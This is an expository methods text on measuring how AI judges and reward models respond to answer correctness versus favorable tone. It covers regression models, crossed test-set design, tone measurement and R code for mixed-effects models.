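$$J_{pkc} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\bar{T}_c + \beta_2(T_{kc} - \bar{T}_c) + gS_c + E_{pkc}.$$

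The new slope $g$ is positivity bias, or how much higher the judge scores a criterion that is one point more desirable when the true scores are the same. A perfect judge has a $g$ of 0. Suppose $g$ is 0.3, and desirability is 6 for clarity and 2 for evasiveness. The bias then raises the clarity score by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points relative to the evasiveness score, whatever the response is like.

Tissera and colleagues used a slightly different form, which subtracts desirability from the average profile before fitting. They found a positivity slope of 0.73 and a normative slope of 0.35. In this form a perfect judge has a positivity slope of 1, because the slope also includes the favorable ratings that targets deserve. Subtracting the normative slope from the positivity slope gives $g$, which is 0.73 − 0.35 = 0.38. The students therefore favored desirable traits more than the targets deserved, but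 this bias made up only about half of the 0.73.

Normative accuracy fell from 0.82 in the simpler model to 0.35 in the extended model. Most of the drop probably comes from separating out desirability, although Tissera and colleagues also improved their measure of the truth in the extended model by adding reports from friends and family. People whom others found attractive were seen with more normative accuracy in the simpler model but with less in the extended one.

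Separating normative accuracy from positivity bias is hard because the average profile is usually favorable, so a judge that scores clarity above evasiveness may be accurate or just generous. Human and colleagues did not try to separate the two. They used the normative slope, 0.90 in their data, as their measure of positivity bias. Jiwa and colleagues found that desirability correlated 0.94 with the average self-description and 0.99 with the average impression that people wanted to make. They treated the two predictors as one and called the combined slope ambiguous.

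Such a high correlation makes the slope estimates less precise. When two predictors correlate at $r$, the standard error of each slope is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At 0.94 it is about three times as large, and at 0.99 about seven times.

In the 2011 thesis *Knowing versus liking*, Rogers found that it is still worthwhile to separate the average profile from desirability. The two were highly correlated, but each independently predicted how 1,027 people rated strangers on video. Rogers then asked other groups to describe the average person's personality. People who described it more accurately also rated individuals more in line with the average profile, so at least part of normative accuracy is knowledge rather than generosity. Developers could run a similar check by asking an AI judge, before it sees any responses, what the average response would score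 on each criterion.

Developers can also choose criteria that weaken the correlation between how desirable a quality is and how common it is. Examples are admitting uncertainty, which is desirable but possibly rare, and wordiness, which is undesirable but common. Negatively worded criteria should keep their original direction. Tissera and colleagues did not reverse-score theirs because that would have reduced the spread of the profile. If a developer turns "evasive" into "not evasive" and does the same for every other fault, all the criteria become desirable, leaving little variation from which to estimate $g$.

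### Positivity bias and favorable wording

Positivity bias depends on the criterion, while a preference for favorable wording depends on the response. A judge with a $g$ of 0.3 may never react to tone. The judge adds the same amount to every response's clarity score and takes the same amount off every evasiveness score, so positivity bias doesn't change how responses rank on each criterion, unlike a preference for favorable wording. Positivity bias matters when someone compares scores across criteria, for example to find a model's weakest point.

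The two can also interact. Cheerful wording might raise a response's scores on every criterion, including evasiveness, or it might make the judge see the response as both clearer and less evasive. The analyst can allow for both by adding valence $V_k$, measured from its average, and its product with desirability:

$$J_{pkc} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\bar{T}_c + \beta_2(T_{kc} - \bar{T}_c) + gS_c + vV_k + hV_kS_c + E_{pkc}.$$

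If desirability is also measured from its average, one point of valence changes the score on a criterion of average desirability by $v$ and changes positivity bias by $h$. Suppose $g$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.05. For a response with average tone, the judge widens the gap between clarity and evasiveness by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. If the response sounds three points more favorable, positivity bias is 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.25, and the gap widens by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. A rubric with only desirable criteria can't separate $v$ from $h$ well, because a more favorable tone raises every score whether the effect comes from $v$ or $h$.

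Physical attractiveness is a reasonable human analogy for tone, since both are pleasing surface features that may affect every judgment. Tissera and colleagues found that the positivity slope rose by 0.07 for each point by which a student rated someone more attractive than others did. Attractiveness that everyone agreed on had no clear effect on that slope (estimate 0.02). Tone is closer to agreed attractiveness, because every AI judge reads the same words. But agreed attractiveness also lowered the normative slope by 0.08, so its estimated effect on $g$ is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. This figure has no published standard error, so it mainly shows that the choice of equation can affect whether a surface feature seems to matter.

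Researchers can let other moderators change each slope in the same way. *Differential associations of knowing and liking with accuracy and positivity bias* examined how well people knew the target and how much they liked them, and *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* examined the effect of instructing people to be accurate.

### Which model to use

A reward model that returns a single number gives no profile. With only one criterion, the average profile is a constant and cannot predict anything, so the truth and bias model is the right choice. The same applies to a judge that reads several criteria but returns one verdict, as Lukassen and colleagues' judges did.

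The social accuracy model suits a judge that scores each criterion separately, or a reward model with several outputs, such as separate scores for correctness and verbosity. It needs a true score for every response on every criterion. If human graders gave only an overall mark, the analyst has to use the truth and bias model instead, with the judge's overall score as the outcome.

The scales must also be comparable. If a judge scores every criterion from 1 to 10, a 7 for clarity and a 4 for completeness form a meaningful profile. Each output of a reward model may have its own arbitrary scale, so a higher number on one output than on another may mean nothing. An analyst can standardize each output and its matching truth across responses, but this removes the average profile and leaves only distinctive accuracy, now in standard deviations.

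Tissera and colleagues used 24 traits and Jiwa and colleagues used 10, but a rubric may have only four or five criteria. So few criteria make normative accuracy and positivity bias hard to estimate, because both rely on differences between criteria. With four criteria, the analyst is effectively fitting two slopes to four points, and adding thousands of responses doesn't help much. Distinctive accuracy is less affected because it relies on differences between responses.

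Separate truth and bias regressions for each criterion may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know whether tone distorts the scores. They show, for instance, whether tone affects helpfulness scores more than correctness scores. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* calls this approach trait accuracy and warns that its results are unstable when judges rate only a few targets. The social accuracy model is more stable because it pools the criteria. It is the better choice when the developer wants to use the profile itself, for example to decide what to fix in a model.

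### Criticisms and alternatives

Pooling criteria into a single distinctive slope can hide large differences between them. Suppose a judge's slope is 0.9 for politeness and 0.1 for correctness, and the responses vary equally on both. The pooled slope is 0.5, which makes the judge look moderately good even though it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Tissera and colleagues note that researchers can build questions about single traits into the model. For AI judges, a separate distinctive slope for correctness seems worth including from the start.

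The usual equation lets slopes vary between judges and between targets but has no term for effects specific to one criterion. A judge may score clarity high on every response for reasons unrelated to clarity's desirability or its average true score. Tissera and colleagues' positivity slope was 50 times its standard error, which is remarkably precise for a slope based on 24 traits. The result is convincing for those traits, but a different list could give a noticeably different slope. This hardly matters if a developer always uses the same rubric. To generalize to other rubrics, the analyst should add an intercept that varies between criteria and expect wider margins of error.

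The data are often too limited to estimate the full model. Jiwa and colleagues let the slopes vary only between targets, because letting them also vary between judges caused convergence problems and the estimated variation was tiny. Tissera and colleagues dropped the terms for individual pairings from their extended model for similar reasons, although the results were much the same with them included. Such simplifications are reasonable for estimating average accuracy, but comparing AI judges requires the judge terms. With only a few judges, it is simpler to give each one its own fixed slopes than to estimate how much judges in general vary.

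Nestler and Back (2015) propose a more flexible alternative in *Using Cross-Classified Structural Equation Models to Examine the Accuracy of Personality Judgments*. They object to two common shortcuts: averaging the judgments across all judges before comparing them with the truth, and computing a separate accuracy figure for each judge. Averaging can make the judges look more accurate than any one of them is, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Separate figures are noisy when each judge rates few targets, and they ignore that the judges rated the same targets.

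In a *cross-classified* model, each score belongs to both a judge and a target, as it does in the social accuracy model. A *structural equation model* can also treat the truth as an unobserved variable reflected in several imperfect measures. If three human graders score each response's correctness, for example, the model can use their disagreements to estimate how noisy the grades are and correct the judge's slope for that noise. It can also estimate several equations at once, such as one for how truth affects tone and another for how both affect the score. It is harder to fit than an ordinary regression and needs more data, so it makes most sense when the human grades are noisy and each response has several.

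## Building a test set in which truth and tone vary separately

An analyst can estimate the effects of accuracy and favorable tone on a score separately only if some correct outputs sound plain and some wrong ones sound favorable. Ordinary outputs may not vary in this way, because a model may also write more cheerfully about problems that are easy for it, so it is safer to build the variation into the test set.

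### Choosing the ground truth

Correctness is easiest to establish when answers can be checked objectively, and a grader's taste in wording can't affect the result. For *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran unit tests on code and compared math answers with known solutions. They had GPT-4o answer each problem several times and kept one right and one wrong answer. Because both answers come from the same model, their style differs less than if a strong model had written one and a weak model the other. This method discards problems that the model always or never solves, and only 228 of 984 coding problems remained. A passing test also doesn't show whether the explanation is clear or the reasoning sound.

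Planted errors suit answers that no program can check. One correct answer in RM-Bench explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong version only replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", so its length and tone hardly change. For most chat questions, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors. People then checked both versions, and fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts passed. However, planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make unprompted. A model that is guessing may become vague, for example, and a judge could learn to notice that. JudgeBench, which *BiasScope* used, has 620 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong, but the design does not keep their tone equal.

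Essays, summaries and advice usually need expert scores, which are expensive and somewhat noisy but measure degrees of quality instead of just right and wrong. Experts also react to tone. If they give cheerful answers higher scores, a judge with the same bias will seem more accurate than it is. A simple precaution is to have the experts grade only the plain version of each answer and give the favorable version the same score. This also halves the grading, but it works only if the two versions differ in nothing except tone.

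Using AI judges to supply the truth labels is risky. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very hard exam questions. Every judge saw the verified solution. When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became its label. The researchers labeled the other 47 answers by hand. The judges' labels are probably accurate enough because the judges could see the solution. If they couldn't, a weakness they all shared, such as a preference for confident wording, would affect the labels.

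### What counts as favorable

Several things can make an answer sound favorable, and a judge may respond differently to each. Take the sentence "The bridge can carry 20 tonnes."

| Kind of favorable text | Example | What it adds to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful wording | "Happily, the bridge can carry 20 tonnes!" | Nothing |
| Praise of the user | "Great question! The bridge can carry 20 tonnes." | Nothing about the bridge |
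| Confident wording | "The bridge can undoubtedly carry 20 tonnes." | That there is no real doubt |
| Favorable claim about the subject | "The bridge is in excellent condition and can carry 20 tonnes." | That its condition is excellent |

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* lists the first three as separate biases, called sentiment, sycophancy and assertiveness. Its definition of sycophancy also includes agreeing with the user, but agreement cannot vary independently of the truth. If a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, "You are absolutely correct" is itself a wrong answer. Praise in a crossed test set should be for the question or the user's effort, never for the user's belief.

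Rewrites that make an answer sound more confident need similar care, and they work best on settled questions. Adding "undoubtedly" to an answer about arithmetic is harmless, but adding it to an answer about a disputed medical treatment makes that answer less accurate.

Favorable claims about the subject can be right or wrong, so they belong with truth rather than tone. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of 480 statistical analyses by language models. An AI judge compared each analysis with the correct interpretation of the data and flagged any that claimed more significance or a larger effect than the data supported. A separate flag, the only one of the two that concerns valence, marked analyses that reached the right conclusion in language that was too positive or too negative, such as celebratory wording about a confounded result.

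A single label for all of this can mislead. The "positive" tone in the test by Xu and colleagues is scholarly wording. In one answer about a man lying on moss, the positive version calls moss and trees "taxonomically associated with a forest biome," while the negative version has "wretched, damp moss" and a "miserable forest." The positive rewrite makes the answer more formal and the negative one makes it gloomy and sarcastic, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. A developer can learn from the positive version how a judge reacts to formality, but very little about how it reacts to cheerfulness.

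It is therefore best to reserve $V$ for cheerful wording and to give praise $P$ and confidence $C$ their own measures and slopes:

$$J = b_0 + tT + b_VV + b_PP + b_CC + E.$$

An analyst can separate the effects of cheerfulness, praise and confidence only if the three vary independently in the test set. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies style this way, with answers rewritten in sixteen versions that cover every combination of warm or cold, confident or hesitant, long or short, and easy or hard to read. An analyst can then estimate the effect of warmth while holding confidence fixed. A developer with a smaller budget can vary cheerfulness alone and keep praise and confidence constant.

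### Measuring tone

Human ratings are the standard against which to check other measures. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten people rate the sentiment of each of 600 sentences from 1 to 7. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When agreement is that high, fewer raters will do. If one rater has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

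$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If we take 0.86 as the reliability of one rater, the reliability is 0.92 for two raters and 0.98 for ten. But Grok 4.1 wrote those sentences to differ in sentiment, and people may agree less about the tone of a long technical answer.

The people rating tone should not know which answers are right, because someone who has spotted a mistake may find a cheerful answer smug. A developer can withhold the solutions, choose raters who cannot easily check the subject, and show each rater only one version of any answer. The developer can then test the blinding by comparing the average tone ratings of right and wrong answers with the same wording, which should be about equal.

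Word lists are free and instant. AFINN, for example, scores common English words from −5 to +5, and the valence of a text is the sum or average of its words' scores. This method doesn't separate tone from subject matter, so "this drug kills cancer cells" gets a negative score although the news is good. These scoring errors can also correlate with whether an answer is correct. In a code review, a correct answer that reports a bug contains words like "error" and "fails," while a wrong answer that finds no bug doesn't, so the correct answer gets a lower valence even if both have the same tone.

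Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared two tools of this type, VADER and TextBlob, with AI judges. Averaged over all sentences, the tools were off by only 0.05 and 0.02 points on the seven-point scale, slightly better than the AI judges' 0.07. But on individual sentences the tools made larger errors than the AI judges, which were off by an average of 0.37 points per sentence. This is Cronbach's problem again, since a tool can have a small average error and still track sentiment poorly, and an estimate of the valence force depends on tracking. A language model is therefore a reasonable substitute for human raters, and a detailed prompt made almost no difference to its sentiment ratings. It should not be one of the judges under test, because a model that rates correct answers as warmer than they are would make the same error in $V$ and in $J$.

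Controlled rewrites are the best basis for the test set because they change the tone while holding constant everything that normally varies with it in existing answers, such as the topic, the difficulty of the question and the model that wrote the answer. Human ratings of a sample of the rewrites can confirm that the tone changed and show by how much. A word list can then screen the whole set for rewrites that lack the intended tone.

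### Crossing truth with tone

The smallest crossed design has four versions of each answer. Suppose a judge scores such versions for 200 questions from 1 to 10, with these results:

| | Plain | Favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "In short, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." Average score: 7 | "Happily enough, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." Average score: 8 |
| Wrong | "In short, water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain." Average score: 3 | "Happily enough, water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain." Average score: 6 |

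Favorable wording adds 1 point to right answers and 3 points to wrong ones, an average of 2. Being right adds 4 points when the wording is plain and 2 when it is favorable, an average of 3. With truth and tone both coded 0 or 1, the basic equation therefore gives a truth force of 3 and a valence force of 2. Adding the product $TV$ to the equation would also capture the smaller effect of tone on right answers, with a coefficient of 1 − 3 = −2.

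Many tests of judges use only two of the four versions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations or professional formatting to wrong answers and degrades the right ones. That is a demanding test of whether a judge can be fooled, but it can't separate the two forces. If the wrong answers are always the favorable ones, then $V = 1 - T$, and the equation becomes

$$J = (b_0 + b) + (t-b)T + E.$$

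The data determine only the difference $t - b$. In the example this is 7 − 6 = 1, the same result as for a judge that ignored tone and responded only weakly to truth, with $t = 1$ and $b = 0$. If right answers always sound better instead, the data determine only the sum $t + b$.

Tests of judges that compare two answers also need to vary truth and tone separately. Lukassen and colleagues put the emotional tone on the better response in one condition and on the worse one in another. The four versions above provide both of these pairings, plus two pairs in which the right and wrong answers share a tone. They also provide a pair of right answers that differ only in tone, which tests most directly whether a judge prefers favorable wording.

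Length and format have to stay fixed across the four versions. A cheerful opening sentence makes an answer longer, so the plain version needs a neutral sentence of about the same length. Exact matching is rarely possible, so the regression should also include word count.

Two levels each of truth and tone are enough to estimate their average effects on the score, but not to show whether those effects are constant. Planting one, two or three errors would show whether the third error lowers the score as much as the first. Adding a mildly cheerful version would show whether the score rises steadily with cheerfulness or falls once the tone becomes excessive.

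Precision depends on the number of questions. Xu and colleagues used 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The average shift for one type of rewrite on one benchmark then has a standard error of about 0.07, and they advise against interpreting differences below 0.15. Halving the standard error would take about 2,000 questions. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) therefore measures how often a judge repeats its verdict on unaltered text, which gives a baseline for the effects of rewriting.

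### RM-Bench as a model

RM-Bench comes close to the design needed here, but it varies style instead of tone. For each prompt, it has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues summarize with three scores. "Normal accuracy" is how often a reward model prefers the right answer when both have the same style. "Easy accuracy" is how often it does so when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard accuracy" is how often it does so when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Since every style appears equally often with right and wrong answers, the gap between easy and hard accuracy reflects style.

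The names "easy" and "hard" fit only if reward models prefer elaborate answers. Most of those tested did, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. Whoever builds a test of tone should likewise not assume which tone a model prefers.

RM-Bench doesn't deliberately vary tone, which is its main gap for measuring valence. Its styles also differ in much more than appearance. The right chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the short style and 351 in the detailed one. GPT-4o produced the short versions by summarizing the long ones, so they leave out information that a judge may reasonably value. Lengths don't always match within a style either. For example, the detailed wrong chat answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones.

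The safety prompts, about a third of the set, are a poor source for a tone test. Some call for a refusal and others for a helpful reply, and the wrong answer does the opposite. A refusal will usually sound less favorable than a helpful reply, so truth and tone vary together within each pair. Accuracy is also too coarse a measure, because it shows which answer got the higher reward but not by how much. A developer can easily fix this by saving the rewards themselves. To build the test set, the developer could start from the detailed plain-text answers to the chat, math and code prompts, and write two versions of each, equal in length, one in a plain tone and one in a favorable tone.

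### Making the rewrites and checking them

It is best to write the plain and favorable versions of the correct answer first, then make the same small substitution in both to create the wrong versions. Any unwanted side effect of the tone rewrite, such as a dropped caveat, will then at least be the same for right and wrong answers.

Language models can do the rewriting, but they tend to change more than asked. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that their text is often more positive than human writing, and that in rewriting an argument this could even turn opposition into support. The plain versions should therefore go through the same rewriting model as the favorable ones, with matching instructions, so that both contain the model's unrequested changes. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in using rewrites to find which features of a response affect a reward model's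 score. Its method has a separate term for changes that all the rewrites share, so it doesn't attribute them to length or confidence.

After rewriting, the developer can rerun the unit tests or compare the final answers again. For prose, a checker who has the correct answer can flag changes in fact and tone separately, as in *Reporting Under Pressure*. A favorable version belongs in the set only if the rewrite changed its tone but not its facts.

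An AI checker that gives only an overall preference is less suitable. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* starts from pairs in which people preferred one response, adds a bias feature, and uses a strong model to remove pairs in which the preference has reversed. This catches rewrites that damaged the better answer. But if tone sways the checker, the checker will also remove the pairs in which tone had the strongest effect, and the remaining set will make judges look less biased than they are.

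Xu and colleagues provide a good example of a human check. Graduate students compared 250 tone rewrites with the originals, with three raters per pair. They rated each rewrite from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equivalent. Overall quality averaged 2.97, and raters judged the rewrite worse in 5.2% of individual ratings.

A standard significance test found no difference from 3, but a small or noisy sample can produce that result even when quality has changed. The researchers added an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen margin, here 0.30 points. The standard deviation was 0.52 across 250 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.033 and a 90% confidence interval of about 2.92 to 3.02, well inside the permitted range of 2.70 to 3.30.

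A judge might lower its score for a quality loss smaller than the 0.30-point margin, so the margin has to be small if the tone effect of interest is small. Good rewrites can also offset bad ones in the average, so pairs in which two or three raters mark the rewrite as worse should be removed or rewritten.

### Units

In the couples and roommate studies, the truth, the bias variable and the judgment usually share one scale. To explain what happens when they don't, West and Kenny use the example of judging a person's IQ, with glasses as the bias variable. The truth and the judgment are both in IQ points, but a person either wears glasses or doesn't. Suppose the truth force is 0.4 and the bias force is 8. The bias force is still easy to interpret, because it means that people with glasses get estimates 8 points higher than equally intelligent people without them.

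Wearing glasses isn't measured in IQ points, so it can push a judgment of IQ up or down but can't pull it toward a particular value. We also can't call the bias force twenty times as strong as the truth force, because one is measured per pair of glasses and the other per IQ point. The directional bias, which is the intercept, depends on how glasses are coded. If 0 means no glasses and 1 means glasses, the intercept describes people without glasses. Coding them as −0.5 and 0.5 instead raises it by 4 points.

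The valence force also depends on how tone is measured. If tone is coded as 0 for plain and 1 for favorable, the force is the number of points that a favorable rewrite adds to the score, which is easy to understand but applies only to rewrites of that strength. Standardizing valence still leaves the result dependent on the test set. If each point of rated valence adds 0.3 points to the score, an increase of one standard deviation adds 0.9 points in a test set where valence has a standard deviation of 3, but only 0.3 points in everyday outputs where it has a standard deviation of 1. Reporting the force per point of rated valence, alongside the range of tone in real outputs, is clearer.

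To put valence on the same scale as true quality, a developer could ask raters who can't check an answer what quality score they would expect from its tone alone. An answer with a favorable tone might then have a valence of 8 and a plain one a valence of 5. Tone bias could again be described as a pull on the score toward a specific value. But the raters would probably also respond to confidence and polish, so this measures something broader than cheerfulness.

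### Matching the outputs that the judge will see

A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers is good for estimating forces but can give a misleading directional bias. Suppose a developer selects such a set from a model's outputs, 80% of which are correct, and a judge calls 65% of the answers in the set correct. Subtracting the set's average truth from the judge's average gives 65 − 50 = +15 points, so the judge looks lenient. Subtracting the average truth of all the outputs instead gives 65 − 80 = −15 points, so the judge looks severe.

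The +15 is correct for the test set. The −15 would be correct for the model's full outputs only if the judge approved 65% of those too, which would mean that its verdicts don't depend on whether an answer is right. Suppose instead that it approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It then approves 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% of the test set, as observed, but 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% of the full outputs. Since 80% of those outputs are right, its directional bias on them is zero.

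The regression gives the same answer if the analyst subtracts 80% from both the scores and the truth. With a truth force of $t$, the directional bias in percentage points is then

$$-15 + 30t,$$

because the full outputs are 30 points more accurate than the test set. Here $t$ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which gives zero. Subtracting 80% from the scores alone is what produces the −15.

The same reasoning applies to tone. If half the test set is gushing and real outputs seldom are, the analyst should center valence on its average in real outputs. A judge's reaction to extreme rewrites also may not carry over to ordinary differences in tone, since few models would write a phrase like "wretched, damp moss."

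Truth and tone are uncorrelated by design in the crossed set, so it can't show how much indirect accuracy a judge gains or loses from tone in practice. To find that out, the developer also needs a set of unedited outputs with measured truth and valence. The developer can then estimate the two forces from the crossed set and $a$, the rise in valence that goes with one extra unit of truth, from the unedited set.

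### When tone is part of the answer

For some tasks, a judge should consider tone. A reply to a grieving user should be gentle, and a cheerful one is bad even if every fact in it is correct. The same holds for condolence letters, replies to angry customers, feedback to a discouraged beginner and explanations of a serious diagnosis. Advertising copy and children's stories may call for cheerfulness. In such tasks, changing only the tone of a response also changes its quality, so a nonzero valence force is not evidence of bias.

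Ghate and colleagues make tone part of the correct answer. In some of their pairs, both responses take the same position and the correct choice is the one whose style matches the user's profile, so a warm response is correct for one user and wrong for another. A developer can adapt this by having people rate how well each response's tone suits the request and counting that rating as part of the truth. The valence force then measures how much the scores favor positive wording beyond what suits the request.

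Leaving these tasks out is simpler and better for a first test. Arithmetic, code and settled factual questions give the clearest results, as long as the judge is told to score only correctness. If it is told to score helpfulness, a friendly explanation may deserve a slightly higher score than a curt one, even in arithmetic.

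## Fitting the model to scores, verdicts and rewards

### A worked example

The judge in this example is invented. It scores right and wrong answers to the same questions, each in a plain version and a warm one, where "warm" means favorable-sounding. Truth and valence both have 10-point scales. Wrong answers have a truth of 2 and right answers 8, while plain versions have a valence of 3 and warm versions 7. The judge's average scores are:

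| | Plain (valence 3) | Warm (valence 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (truth 2) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Right (truth 8) | 7.0 | 8.6 |

Being right adds 3 points in both columns. The truth values are 6 points apart, so the truth force is $t = 3/6 = 0.5$. Warm wording adds 1.6 points in both rows, and the valence values are 4 points apart, so the valence force is $b = 1.6/4 = 0.4$. The four scores average 6.3 and the truth averages 5, so the directional bias is $b_0 = 1.3$. Together these give

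$$J = 5 + 1.3 + 0.5\,(T-5) + 0.4\,(V-5).$$

For a warm wrong answer, this is 6.3 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 5.6, as in the table. Real averages rarely fit this well, so the model may also need the product term $TV$.

This judge's lowest score for any kind of right answer is 7.0 and its highest for any kind of wrong answer is 5.6, so a developer who checked only the ranking would find no problem. With a pass mark of 5, however, the warm wrong answer passes. Without the judge's leniency, it would score 4.3 and fail, as the plain version does with 4.0.

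### When tone reverses a ranking

Now lower the truth force to 0.2 and leave everything else alone. The plain right answer gets 6.3 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 6.1, the warm wrong answer gets 6.3 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 6.5, and the wrong answer wins. In general, a worse but warmer answer outscores a better one when

$$b \times (\text{valence gap}) > t \times (\text{truth gap}).$$

The left side is 1.6 for both judges. The right side is 3.0 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so two judges with the same valence force can differ in whether tone changes their rankings.

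When the less accurate answer leads by 4 points in valence, the first judge also prefers it if the truth gap is smaller than 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 points. For example, it would score a warm answer with a truth of 6 above a plain one with a truth of 8. A test set with only blatant errors wouldn't reveal this. The same valence force probably does more harm as models improve, because the answers a judge compares become closer in quality.

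The rule describes average scores, and individual scores vary around them. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The first judge then scores the plain right answer higher than the warm wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 92% if both had the same tone.

### Many questions and several judges

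With several judges, each can have its own directional bias and forces. Let $i$ stand for the judge, $q$ for the question and $k$ for one of the four outputs written for that question. After the usual centering,

$$J_{ik} = (b_0 + u_{0i} + w_q + x_k) + (t + u_{1i})\,T_k + (b + u_{2i})\,V_k + E_{ik}.$$

The three $u$ terms are judge $i$'s departures from the average directional bias, truth force and valence force. The term $w_q$ allows for questions whose answers all score high or low, and $x_k$ allows for individual outputs that all judges score high or low. For example, if a rewrite contains an odd phrase that every judge dislikes, a regression without $x_k$ would treat five judges' reactions to that phrase as five separate pieces of evidence.

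Mistakes of this kind can change conclusions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared two tests on the votes of ten judges. One treated every vote as independent, and the other treated each pair of responses as a single observation. On repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of a benchmark, the first found a significant difference in 79% of samples and the second in 52%.

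The effects of truth and tone may also vary from question to question, so the code below gives each question its own slopes. If a model leaves out real variation, that variation can end up in the residual. In a simulation in *Inference of Random Effects for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2021), the true residual variance was 1, and a model that omitted one source of variation overestimated it by about 1.5, roughly the variance of the missing source.

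The code is for lme4, a package for the statistical language R:

```r
library(lme4)

# judge, question and output are factors
d$score_c   <- d$score   - mean(d$truth)
d$truth_c   <- d$truth   - mean(d$truth)
d$valence_c <- d$valence - mean(d$valence)

# Many judges: estimate how judges in general vary
many <- lmer(score_c ~ truth_c + valence_c +
               (1 + truth_c + valence_c | judge) +
               (1 + truth_c + valence_c || question) +
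               (1 | output), data = d)

# A few judges: give each one its own three numbers
few <- lmer(score_c ~ 0 + judge + judge:truth_c + judge:valence_c +
              (1 + truth_c + valence_c || question) +
              (1 | output), data = d)
```

The second model gives a directional bias, a truth force and a valence force for each judge. If there is only one judge and one score per output, the analyst has to drop the output term, because the data can't separate it from random error.

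### What counts as a separate judge

Running one judge ten times on the same outputs averages out the randomness in its scores and gives a more precise estimate of that judge's valence force, but it provides no information about other judges. If the analyst labels the runs as separate judges, the software will estimate that judges hardly differ and report misleadingly narrow margins of error for judges in general.

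Treating runs as respondents can make sense when the question is about one model. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) did this to study how language models judge "if" statements, fitting a separate regression for each model. It had to drop the varying slopes because the software could not estimate them properly, as would be expected if the runs were nearly alike.

Collecting more scores from one judge doesn't remove its bias. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models judge one another's answers to 80 two-turn questions. They repeatedly drew one judge at random and compared its ranking with the whole panel's. The single judge's top-ranked model differed from the panel's about half the time, whether the judge scored 5 or 50 answers per question from each model.

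Five real judges are still too few to show how much judges in general vary. Suppose their valence forces are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the analyst knows each one exactly. The standard deviation is 0.16, but if valence forces follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among all such judges runs from 0.09 to 0.45. Practically every judge favors warm text if the true value is 0.09, but about one in five penalizes it if the true value is 0.45. The average valence force is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.60, and asking these five judges more questions would not narrow it.

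Researchers with few judges therefore often estimate each one separately. Zhu and colleagues treated their five judges' leniencies as fixed constants, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did the same with its two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. By contrast, *AMEL* (2026), which tested how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, used 12 models from five providers and estimated the variation between them. Differences between models accounted for 2.6% of the variance in its measure of bias, and differences between items accounted for 6.6%. Even with 12 models, its author declined to extrapolate to untested model families.

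These calculations also assume that the judges are independent draws from some larger population, which is doubtful when developers trained several of them from the same base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by reward. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

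Christian and colleagues tested whether the training data explained the difference by training their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Gemma-based reward models may therefore have a higher valence force, since words about love and friendship are warm. This needs a direct test, because a preference among one-word answers to grand questions may not extend to the tone of a coding explanation.

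An analyst should record each judge's base model and avoid treating five reward models built on Llama as a sample of reward models in general. Different bases don't guarantee independence, though. Hossain and colleagues summarized a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ by its effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

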